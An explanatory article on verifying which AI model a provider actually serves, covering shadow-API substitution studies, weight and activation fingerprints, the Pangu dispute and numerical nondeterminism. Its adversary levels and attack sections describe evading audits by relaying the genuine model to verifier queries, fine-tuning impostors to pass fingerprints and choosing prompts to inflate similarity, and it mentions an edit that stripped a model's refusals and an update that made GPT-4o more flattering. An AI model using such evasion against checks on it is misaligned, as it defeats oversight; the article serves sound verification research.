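# Authenticating deployed AI models by measurement alone: how such identity checks work and what they can prove

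## What an observational identity check is and what it must withstand

An observational identity check tests which AI model a system is running by measuring quantities the model already produces. It adds nothing to the model's weights, training or outputs. A verifier records reference measurements from the genuine model at a trusted moment and later compares new measurements with them. The provider, who runs the model, may be dishonest.

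Most users of large language models must take the provider's word for which model they are using, because they have no access to the model itself. They send text to an API, the interface through which programs reach a hosted model, and get text back under a model name that the provider chose. Regulators have much the same problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that an auditor who examines a model before its release cannot tell from the public name alone whether the released system is the one that passed.

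Asking a model what it is works badly as an identity check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models to identify themselves. At best, the answers named a family and a developer, and they gave technical details such as the model's size correctly less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt (instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's message) claimed that the model was Meta's Llama, the answers usually failed to identify even the family and developer. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, reports that users tried about 300 times to make one anonymous model disclose its origin and never got a credible answer.

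### Evidence that substitution happens

The most detailed evidence concerns shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known proprietary models without disclosing where their answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, counting each model name at each provider as one endpoint. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of queries and finds the known model whose responses are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the third sold a "GPT-4o-mini" that matched Qwen2.5-7B.

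The eleven mismatches behind that headline figure are not equally strong evidence of substitution. Four point to another developer's model, and seven point to another model in the advertised model's family. In two of those seven (GPT-4o-mini matching GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini matching GPT-5), the matched model is larger and more expensive than the advertised one, so substituting it would not save money. Some of the mismatches may be LLMmap's errors. On six test endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest service 3% of the time and missed substitution 5% of the time, but six endpoints are a weak basis for estimating error rates. The researchers treat a match as support for a model's identity but not as proof of it.

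Results look far better in a more open market. The shadow-API study excluded OpenRouter, a routing platform, because it discloses which provider handles each request. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, put 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell", to 96 OpenRouter endpoints of 13 open models, four times each, and compared the answers with profiles of 94 models. The audit cost $7.20. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they were sold as. One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st of 94. Its answers gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three tries. The billed token counts for three test messages were 20, 43 and 24, exactly as expected for Gemma 4, whereas Maverick's would have been 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it serves Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. Another endpoint,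 sold as Kimi K2.5, answered as that model does with its reasoning mode turned off, and the other two cases remain unresolved.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, also report silent substitutions among ten commercial gateways. Substitution does happen, but how common it looks depends heavily on where one samples, and nobody has a representative figure for the whole market.

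### What there is to measure

A language model runs a calculation called a forward pass, which turns the text so far into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A toy model with a three-token vocabulary is enough to show what a verifier might read.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and the model represents it as the two numbers x = (1, 2). The weights are the fixed numbers that training produced. Let the first layer have two rows of weights, (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each row by x and adding up gives

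h = (1·1 + 0·2, −1·1 + 1·2) = (1, 1).

These intermediate numbers are the activations. The last layer holds one row of weights per token: (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "London" and (1, −1) for "Rome". Multiplying each row by h gives the logits, the raw scores 3, 1 and 0. To turn logits z into probabilities, the model computes

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + exp(z(3))],

which comes to 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Their logarithms, the logprobs, are −0.170, −2.170 and −3.170. The software then draws a token, usually "Paris", and the user sees that word and nothing else. Real models do this with billions of weights and many more layers.

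Changing a single weight, the 2 in the row for "Paris", to 1.9 lowers the logprob of "Paris" to −0.186 and its probability to 0.830. A verifier who can read logprobs can detect this change with one query if the numerical noise is smaller than the change. A verifier who sees only words needs several thousand answers to distinguish a model that answers "Paris" 84.4% of the time from one that does so 83.0% of the time.

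Access therefore matters a great deal, and it varies among verifiers. The developer can read the weights, and so can an inspector to whom the provider gives access, or anyone once the developer publishes them. Activations exist only inside the serving process, so reading them requires the cooperation of whoever runs it. Customers can see logprobs when the provider chooses to return them. Cai and colleagues found that seven of eleven providers returned some in March 2025, ranging from the 20 most likely tokens at OpenAI and DeepSeek down to a single token. Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Providers can also withdraw access, and several restricted an API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct full sets of logits.

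Every user can see a model's text, but small changes to the model are hard to detect from text alone. A common example is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about chance. A verifier who also has a copy of the weights can learn more from the text. *DiFR* (2025) compared about 500,000 tokens from each of several public providers of Llama 3.1 8B with the output of a local copy, and some providers diverged clearly more than others. *DiFR* interprets this as a difference in how the providers run the model and makes no claim about quality.

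### Observing without altering

Another family of methods puts a mark in the model on purpose, and these methods are not observational in the sense used here. A developer can fine-tune a model so that a secret phrase triggers a set reply (a backdoor fingerprint), or bias the choice of tokens so that the text carries a statistical pattern (a watermark). Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that these marks need the model owner's cooperation in advance, so an outside auditor cannot apply them to a model already in service. A watermark may also be weak evidence of which model is running, since a provider can put the same one on several models.

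Sending test queries is still observational, because the model handles a test question with the same weights and code as any other. A verifier can also do without test questions and take measurements from ordinary traffic. The difference matters for security, because a provider may recognise a test query and treat it specially. Researchers use the labels "passive" and "active" inconsistently. Miao and colleagues class LLMmap as passive fingerprinting because it leaves the model unmodified, while the shadow-API researchers describe the same tool as active because it sends queries.

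### A file's identity and a running system's identity

Software engineers identify files by a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that, in practice, no two different files share. A matching hash is excellent evidence that two weight files are identical, but no evidence that the machine answering a customer has loaded that file. A provider can compute the hash of the genuine file and serve a different one, or load the genuine file and alter the weights in memory. The hash is also too strict, since saving the same weights in another file format changes it.

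Even the right model file does not fully determine the deployed system. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a hosted model's configuration also includes system prompts, document retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, serving code and hardware. Providers change these on their own schedules, often without changing the model's public name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days without changing the model's name.

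Identifiers that providers supply have not solved the problem. OpenAI's API returned a system_fingerprint field, which the company's documentation says identifies the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values from six model names between March and May 2026, holding the prompt, seed and settings fixed. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no single value accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. This was also true of dated names, which are supposed to be frozen. Users cannot tell from the field whether the weights had changed or only the servers.

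*Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* (Coslett, 2026) extends the point to credentials. A deployment can authenticate its files, keys and software agents without anyone verifying which network is computing. This gap exists, though Coslett's company, Fall Risk AI, has patents pending and so an interest in it. Attestation uses hardware to address the gap, producing a signed statement about what a machine has loaded. An observational check instead measures the network while it runs.

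### Four questions about identity

Someone who asks "is this model X?" may mean any of four things:

- Are these the same weights?
- Does this model descend from that one, for instance by fine-tuning?
- Does it behave the same?
- Did this model produce this particular output?

An endpoint often behaves differently from the reference model even though it runs the same weights, for example because it has a different system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) examined nine OpenRouter endpoints and found that five reported more input tokens than the auditor had sent, a sign of a hidden prompt. Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, rejected all five. Those rejections may well be correct about behaviour, but all five could be false accusations if they are taken as findings about weights. According to Parikh's account of the same work,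 the test wrongly rejects honest models 67% of the time once someone injects a prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same named model, and they attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level computing code. Tests of this kind measure the service as delivered. *KBF* (2026), another such audit, explicitly states that it tests the served endpoint and not the weights in isolation.

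The quantised models that defeated the text classifiers had different weights from the originals, but the classifiers could not detect a difference in behaviour. A correct identity match also does not guarantee quality. In the shadow-API study, all three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the advertised model, yet they scored about 37% on a medical exam benchmark, against 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with a reduced reasoning budget.

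Showing that one model derives from another requires separate evidence, because two models can answer alike when their training data is similar. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's nearest neighbour among Parikh's 94 profiles. This suggests that one may derive from the other, but Parikh does not claim that it does.

The question about a particular output is the most demanding, because the evidence must apply to that output and not just to the service in general. In the scheme described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), for example, the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers for each request, together with their hashes. The client later recomputes a chosen block inside protected hardware and compares the result with the record.

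### Enrol, measure, decide

Every observational check has the same three steps. In enrolment, the verifier records a reference r from the genuine model. Later, the verifier takes a measurement m from the system in question, then accepts the system if some distance d(m, r) is at most a threshold τ. The check must accept the genuine model and reject anything else. It makes a false reject when it rejects the genuine model, and a false accept when it accepts something else. Raising τ reduces false rejects but increases false accepts, so adjusting the threshold alone cannot fix a measurement that separates models poorly.

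IRIS, a system that Zhang, Zhang and Qin built, is a working example of these steps. It asks models for random digits or coin flips because each model's choices are biased in a different way. During enrolment, the auditor collects such strings from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, describes each string by 179 numbers, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the genuine model wrote it. A string's score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so strings less typical of the genuine model score higher. The auditor then averages the score over batches of genuine responses and sets the threshold so that an honest endpoint exceeds it with no more than a chosen probability α. The auditor also fixes the number of queries before contacting the suspect endpoint, then sends that many and applies the threshold. An auditor who set the threshold after seeing the suspect's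 answers could choose it to produce the verdict they wanted.

IRIS also handles partial substitution, or dilution. If P is the distribution of the genuine model's responses and R that of the substitute, a provider who diverts a fraction ε of requests produces the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

For pairs of models that it could already separate well, IRIS detected the dilution 85% of the time on average at ε = 0.3, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Detecting smaller fractions takes more queries, roughly in inverse proportion to ε.

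Enrolment is easy to get wrong, and if a reference profile includes an impostor's answers, the check will tend to accept that impostor. Parikh built the reference profiles through OpenRouter's default routing, which picks a provider automatically, and later estimated that about 17% of the answers in the Mistral Small 3.2 profile had come from the endpoint that the audit flagged. All four mismatches remained after rescoring against clean profiles.

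It is harder to test whether a check rejects everything else than whether it accepts the genuine model. An experimenter can measure false rejects by running the genuine model many times, but a false-accept rate covers only the other models that were tested, and the next impostor may not be among them. Parikh's method always picks the nearest of its 94 profiles, and how well it could reject a model that has no profile is untested. Xi's protocol for anonymous models allows a third verdict, "cannot attribute", when the evidence is too weak to support either answer.

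### Five levels of adversary

How hard it is to make everything else fail the check depends on who is trying to pass it. The five levels below range from no adversary to one that no measurement can be expected to defeat.

1. **Honest mistake.** The provider means to serve the right model and something goes wrong, such as an outdated copy of the weights or a faulty routing rule. The Kimi K2.5 endpoint with its reasoning apparently off could be a case of this.
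2. **Cheap substitution with no attempt to hide it.** The provider serves a cheaper model under a dearer name and relies on nobody checking. The endpoint that sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick looks like this from outside, though nobody has established intent.
3. **Deliberate imitation without the genuine weights.** The adversary knows the check and shapes another system to pass it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a 2026 demonstration that fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass fingerprinting audits.
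4. **A provider that holds the genuine weights and controls the serving software.** It can recognise a verifier's queries and answer those with the genuine model while users get another one, which is a relay.
5. **An adversary that also controls the measuring hardware.** It can falsify the readings themselves. Attestation has the same limit: Ristea and Mavroudis note that it gives no protection against a provider who controls the attestation infrastructure from end to end.

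The market measurements above cover levels 1 and 2. A provider that had successfully imitated or relayed a model would have gone undetected and been counted among Parikh's 92 matches.

Level 4 is easy to reach. Any developer that hosts its own closed model is at that level by default. For an open-weight model, so is anyone who downloads the file and has the hardware to run it occasionally. Such a provider still has a reason to cheat, because keeping one genuine copy for occasional audits costs much less than serving every customer from it.

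## Identifying a model from its weights and internal representations

Most methods for identifying a model from its weights or activations come from disputes over intellectual property. Developers often build new models by training existing ones further, and some present the result as their own work, so these methods test whether one model descends from another. Authenticating a deployed model usually means checking that it is running an exact set of weights, and a measurement that reliably detects descent can be poorly suited to this.

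### Products of weight matrices

The simplest way to compare two models is to put each model's weights in one long vector and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *HuRef* (2024), observed that this direction hardly changes once pretraining has converged, even if developers later fine-tune the model. But anyone who copies a model can defeat the comparison without any training, by reordering the network's activations and rearranging the weights to match, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

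In the toy model with two activations and three tokens, the first layer had the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the last layer had (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). We can swap the two activations by exchanging the rows of the first layer and the two entries in every row of the last. Every text still gets the same logits, including 3, 1 and 0 for the sentence about France, but the cosine similarity between the old and new lists of ten weights is exactly 0. Multiplying the last layer by the first still gives the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1), because each entry is a sum over the activations and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

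HuRef uses the same cancellation inside attention, the part of a language model through which each token draws on other tokens. An attention layer multiplies the tokens' vectors by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects how strongly one token attends to another. A copier can therefore replace W_Q with W_Q C and W_K with W_K C⁻ᵀ, where C is any invertible matrix (a rotation, for instance), and the model behaves as before:

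(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

HuRef also cancels a reordering of the token vectors by multiplying the product on both sides by E, the input vectors of a chosen set of tokens. The inspector compares the resulting terms, such as E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ, between two models by cosine similarity. The computation needs the weights of only a few layers. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef then turns the terms into an image that people can compare by eye, and backs it with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show, without revealing the weights, that the developer computed the fingerprint correctly.

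In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef identified the correct base model for all 48 modified models in a test covering six base families. Like Parikh's audit, this test only required choosing the nearest candidate, whereas disputes are usually about whether any candidate is the parent.

### Comparing activations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare what two models compute instead of what they store. They run both models on the same m prompts and record the activations of one layer. This gives a matrix X for one model and Y for the other, each with one row per prompt. The number of columns can differ, so the method also works on models of different widths. From X they form the Gram matrix K_X = XXᵀ, an m × m table whose entry (i, j) is large when prompts i and j produce similar activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the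 two models' tables agree:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √[HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)],

HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)².

Here tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ subtracts averages. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that three prompts produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in model A. Each activation already averages zero across the prompts, so H has no effect, and the Gram matrix has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Model B is a disguised copy of A with the two activations swapped and doubled, giving (0, 2), (2, 0) and (−2, −2). Its Gram matrix is four times A's. The trace is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two Gram matrices, which is 10 for A with itself, 160 for B with itself and 40 for A with B. The factor (m − 1)² cancels, so CKA = 40/√(10 · 160) = 1, the highest possible score, despite the swap and doubling. Model C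 has a single activation, with the values 1, −1 and 0 on the three prompts. Its sums are 4 with itself and 2 with A, so its CKA with A is 2/√(10 · 4) = 0.32.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the original model and 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.9585 on average across all pairs of layers, while unrelated models such as Mistral 7B scored 0.2361. The score stayed high after fine-tuning on up to 700 billion tokens, and after pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, had removed up to 90% of the parameters. It also separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA and Amber, two models with the same architecture that other developers trained from scratch.

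*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) later replicated REEF in a harder test on 22 suspect models, deliberately keeping close relatives of the true parent among the candidates. REEF ranked the correct parent first for 15 of the 22 and among the top three for 21. It seems to identify the right model family reliably, but is less reliable at picking the exact parent within it.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

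REEF needs prompts, and its scores depend on which ones the inspector chooses. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, avoid prompts altogether by computing numbers from the weights that no reordering or invertible remapping can change. For each of the first eight layers they form two products:

X_σ = W_Q W_Kᵀ and X_λ = W_Qᵀ W_K.

SELF takes the singular values of the first product, X_σ, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along its main directions. Reordering the token vectors with a permutation matrix P turns X_σ into P X_σ Pᵀ, which has the same singular values. SELF takes the eigenvalues of the second product, X_λ, which are the factors by which the matrix scales the vectors whose direction it preserves. Remapping the queries and keys turns X_λ into Cᵀ X_λ C⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. SELF keeps the 256 largest values of each kind per layer and rescales each set to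 unit length. The fingerprint is 4,096 numbers, and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints.

With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B as originals, most known derivatives fell within a distance of 21, and ten unrelated models were all beyond 34. The hardest related case, a Llama that had been heavily pruned without retraining, was at a distance of 23.25. Reordering the vectors throughout OPT-1.3B, a small open model, changed its logits by less than 0.0001 and its fingerprint by 0.0049, which is consistent with the algebra.

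The table compares the methods on derivatives of Llama 2 7B. The first three result columns show similarities that Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured, and the last shows SELF's distance, where a small value means the models are related.

| Derivative | Further training | Raw weight direction | HuRef terms | REEF | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.85 |
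| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.46 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 | 1.21 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 | 12.66 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 | 12.71 |

HuRef's terms weaken with further training, which the perfect score on 48 models did not show. But HuRef did much better than REEF on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven base models. Zhang, Xu and Zheng report an accuracy of 98.3% for HuRef, 89.4% for REEF and 99.6% for SELF. SELF's figure is slightly inflated because they chose its threshold of 24 partly to maximize accuracy on that benchmark, although any threshold from 22 to 26 would have kept accuracy above 99%. HuRef and SELF were nearly equal in AUC, a measure of separation that does not depend on a threshold, at 0.987 and 0.986.

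### Why tolerance is a defect for exact identity

All these methods treat a fine-tuned copy as a match. That is correct for testing whether one model descends from another, but wrong for checking that a provider runs the model a regulator approved, because a fine-tuned copy is a different model.

In SELF's results, copies of Qwen2.5-7B quantised to 4 and 8 bits are at a distance of 0.0041 from the original, far below the threshold of 24. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the developer trained to follow instructions, is at 0.6330. An "abliterated" version, which someone has edited so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, is at the same distance to four decimal places. The edit probably did not change the query and key matrices of the first eight layers, which are the only weights SELF uses. If so, no threshold could tell these two models apart, even though a safety auditor may need to know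 whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

A stricter threshold would help detect changes that do alter the fingerprint. The quantised copies are close to the original but not identical, so a check that required the 4,096 numbers to be nearly equal would probably detect them. But it would lose the tolerance the method was designed to have, and an inspector who has the weights file can establish exact equality more simply with a hash.

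The experiments also mostly test the wrong adversary for authentication. A developer hiding a model's origin wants the copy to look different from the original, so robustness in these experiments means that the copy still looks similar. A dishonest provider wants a different model to look like the genuine one. Zhang, Xu and Zheng tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to move its fingerprint towards that of Qwen2.5-7B. The attacked model became useless as a language model, and its fingerprint was still at a distance of about 52.7 from Qwen's and only 6.1 from Llama's. This is some evidence that SELF resists imitation without the genuine weights (level 3), but it comes from one kind of attack, run by SELF's own designers. For authentication, the other evidence for these methods covers levels 1 and 2. They would catch an honest mix-up or a crude substitution by an unrelated model, provided that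 the inspector reads the weights actually in use. A provider at level 4 can get around this check by handing over the genuine file instead of the weights in use.

### The Pangu dispute

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), who published as the "Honest AGI Community", used a weight fingerprint to accuse Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and misreporting how it was made. Pangu Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative blocks and sends each token to a few of them. Qwen2.5-14B is an ordinary "dense" model. They alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B, which means turning a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its blocks and training further.

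The measurement is very simple. Each layer l has four attention matrices: the query and key matrices, a value matrix and an output matrix. For each type M, Yoon and colleagues compute the standard deviation of all the weights in the matrix,

σ(l, M) = std(M_l),

so that a model yields four curves, each with one point per layer. They rescale every curve to mean 0 and variance 1 and stretch the shorter one by interpolation if the models differ in depth. The score for each matrix type is the correlation between the two models' curves. The inspector needs the weights but no prompts. Reordering the weights within a matrix has no effect on its standard deviation, and the rescaling removes any overall change of size.

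The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models tested had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' curves also matched closely in the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer. As a control, Yoon and colleagues checked known derivatives and found the expected similarity. These included a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a dense one.

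Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation in July 2025, stating that it had not produced Pangu by further training another company's model.

The correlation is high enough to need an explanation, but it does not prove descent. Curves like these correlate easily. Any two models whose standard deviations rise in a straight line with depth correlate perfectly, even if one has values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 over three layers and the other has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Neighbouring layers also tend to be alike, so a curve of several dozen points holds much less independent evidence than it seems to. Yoon and colleagues say that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history, and correlations within the Qwen family range from 0.4 to 0.9. Twelve models are too few to establish how often unrelated models with similar designs would reach 0.927.

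Yoon and colleagues' claim that the fingerprint survives enormous amounts of further training is partly circular. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens (Yoon and colleagues' conclusion says 15 trillion), and they cite the remaining similarity to Qwen as proof that the method is robust. That follows only if Pangu did start from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. The measurements also provide no support for the paper's claims about Huawei's motives or its assertion that the model's core contributors were probably aware of misconduct.

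### Exact tests of independence

The Pangu measurement had no known probability of error. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides one for testing the hypothesis that two models began from independent random weights. By this definition, two models trained on the same data from different random starts are independent, and so is a model trained only on another's outputs.

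The test uses the same fact that defeated the raw comparison of weights, that the hidden units of a network (the positions that hold its activations) have no natural order. Before training, the units are interchangeable random draws, and standard training algorithms treat them all alike. Any reordering of a model's units was therefore as likely to come out of training as the order it actually has. So an inspector can shuffle the units of the first model T times and ask how often a shuffled copy resembles the second model at least as closely as the original does. If this happens k times, then, leaving ties aside,

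p = (1 + k)/(T + 1).

If the two models are independent, the original order of units is no more likely to give the best match than any shuffled order, so the p-value is equally likely to take any of its possible values. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, each unit still resembles the unit in the same position in the other model, and almost every shuffle makes the match worse. The p-value is exact, meaning that a test at the 1% level flags independent models as related 1% of the time. This guarantee requires assumptions about how the first model was trained but none about the second, so a developer can rely on it without trusting the suspect.

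With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster version of the test. They pair each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and test whether the pairing preserves the original order. With four units, an independent model would reproduce the order by chance once in 24 cases. The chance is far smaller in real layers, which have thousands of units. Zhu and colleagues combine the results across layers.

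The tests covered 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. All 69 related pairs gave negligible p-values, and in the faster version these were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, the smallest value the software could represent. The related models included Code Llama and Llemma, whose raw weight direction had looked unrelated to Llama 2 in the earlier table. Their units evidently still lined up with the original's, so the low similarity in that table may be due more to comparing whole models as single lists than to how far training had moved them. Comparing output probabilities worked less well, since Code Llama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

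One control addresses the weakness in the Pangu case. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, data and code, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests did not flag the two models as related.

The exact test misses the relationship if a copier shuffles the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test for this case. In most current models, each hidden unit in a feed-forward block has a row in two different matrices, and both rows must move together for the model to keep working. The test matches units between the two models using each matrix separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It works across different architectures and can identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta kept when it pruned that model to make Llama 3.2 3B. This test has not been proven exact, but on the 141 independent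 pairs its output behaved like a proper p-value. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual feed-forward blocks from scratch.

This second test would have been better evidence about Pangu than the correlation of standard deviations. A positive result shows that two models share weights somewhere in their history, but not whether one is a fine-tuned copy of the other or both are copies of a common ancestor. The test also cannot confirm that a deployed model is exactly the approved one, because it is so sensitive to shared ancestry that any fine-tuned copy of the approved model produces the same tiny p-value.

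### Scores that move while the models stay the same

The choice of prompts can also make a similarity score misleading. Zhang, Xu and Zheng recomputed REEF's score between Llama 2 7B and seven unrelated models on five sets of prompts. On TruthfulQA, the scores were between 0.19 and 0.24. On SST2, a collection of film-review sentences, the scores for the same unaltered models were between 0.59 and 0.68. An accuser who could choose the prompts could therefore make unrelated models look much more alike, especially to a court that had seen only the thresholds from TruthfulQA.

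HuRef's terms also depend on the choice of input tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for tokens that would make two unrelated models look alike, and raised the similarity between Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%, again without changing either model. The attack required the weights of both models and control over the input.

Scores can also fall when a model's function has not changed. REEF's proof covers reordering the activations and multiplying all of them by one common factor. But if someone multiplies only the first activation of model A by 10 and divides the weights applied to it by 10, the output stays the same while the CKA between the old and new versions drops from 1 to 0.80. This example illustrates the formula and is not a demonstrated attack, since the normalisation steps in real language models restrict such rescaling. *Beyond QA Matching* also standardised each activation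 before comparing models, which would undo this change. Zhu and colleagues report that certain changes to the weights of a derived model evade HuRef but not their own second test.

### Who may claim a fingerprint

Even a reliable fingerprint can't establish who owns a model. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, object that passive fingerprints, which include HuRef and REEF, have no resistance to false claims, because anyone with the necessary access can compute a model's fingerprint and present it as their own. The scores are also the same whichever model is treated as the original, so someone who copied Llama could accuse its developer with the same evidence. HuRef and REEF also require access to the suspect's weights, and an accuser could bring a baseless claim to obtain them.

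iSeal's answer is to put a secret into the model. A registration authority picks a random key and uses it to set up an encoder, a small separate network that scrambles text. The developer then trains the language model to recover the original text from the scrambled version. In a dispute, a judge sends scrambled text to the suspect's API and checks whether the original comes back. Xiong and colleagues report that this succeeded on all 12 models they tested, against more than ten attacks, including some in which the thief alters the model's answers. But the method changes the model, so it is not an observational check.

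A developer can meet much of the objection without altering the model by computing the reference fingerprint before release and depositing a hash of it with a trusted third party, who records the date. Someone who later computes the same fingerprint from the published weights can show only a later date. The order was never in doubt in the Pangu case, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 before Huawei released Pangu. But a timestamp proves who held the model first, not who trained it, so a thief who registered a leaked model before its developer did would have the earlier record. iSeal's registration authority would face the same difficulty.

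A customer or regulator who only wants to know which model is running cares less about ownership, but still needs a reference that nobody can change afterwards. If the deposited reference also fixes the prompts and the layer, neither side can later choose inputs that favour its case.

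## Separating numerical noise from a different model

The same weights do not produce exactly the same activations on every run, even when a reference fixes the prompts and the layer. The differences are tiny, but they mean a verifier cannot simply check for identical numbers and has to decide how much variation to accept.

### Why identical weights give different numbers

Computers hold a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the only whole numbers available between 256 and 512 are the even ones. Adding 256, 1 and 1 can therefore give two answers:

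(256 + 1) + 1 = 256,

256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

In the first line, the computer rounds 257 down to 256, then adds the other 1 and rounds down to 256 again. In the second, it adds the two 1s first, and their sum, 2, is large enough to change the total.

The activations in a language model come from sums of thousands of terms, and the order of the additions depends on conditions unrelated to the weights. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and its kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) split long sums differently depending on the batch size. The type of GPU, the software version and the number of GPUs sharing the work also affect the order. *DiFR* points out that in a mixture-of-experts model, even the choice of expert blocks for a token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

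A model's answers vary from one run to the next because the load on the server changes, and with it the batch size, according to a passage quoted in *11th September 2025* (2025) on Simon Willison's blog. The blog post *Batch-Invariant Kernels* explains that a well-implemented forward pass already gives the same result every time if the batch is the same. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that the usual explanation, that a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

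In He's experiment, the model Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times. The software always chose the most likely token, so there was no deliberate randomness, but the runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another. Presumably two tokens had almost equal scores at that point, and rounding decided between them. Once two answers differ by a word, the model computes every later token from different text, so a rounding error can lead to a different paragraph.

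Thinking Machines Lab also wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the work. A verifier with the same kernels, software and type of GPU as the provider could require an exact match. But providers use several types of GPU and often their own software, so *DiFR* predicts that most verifiers will still need a tolerance.

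### Replaying the provider's answer

A verifier usually replays the provider's answer by feeding it, along with the prompt, into a trusted copy of the model and comparing the copy's computations with the provider's, position by position. If the verifier generated a fresh answer instead, the two texts would soon differ.

Replaying a text is also faster than generating it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. *DiFR* estimates that replaying often handles three to five times as many tokens per second. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, puts the gain at up to 100 times. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation are far slower. The proof system zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a single run of Llama 2 13B.

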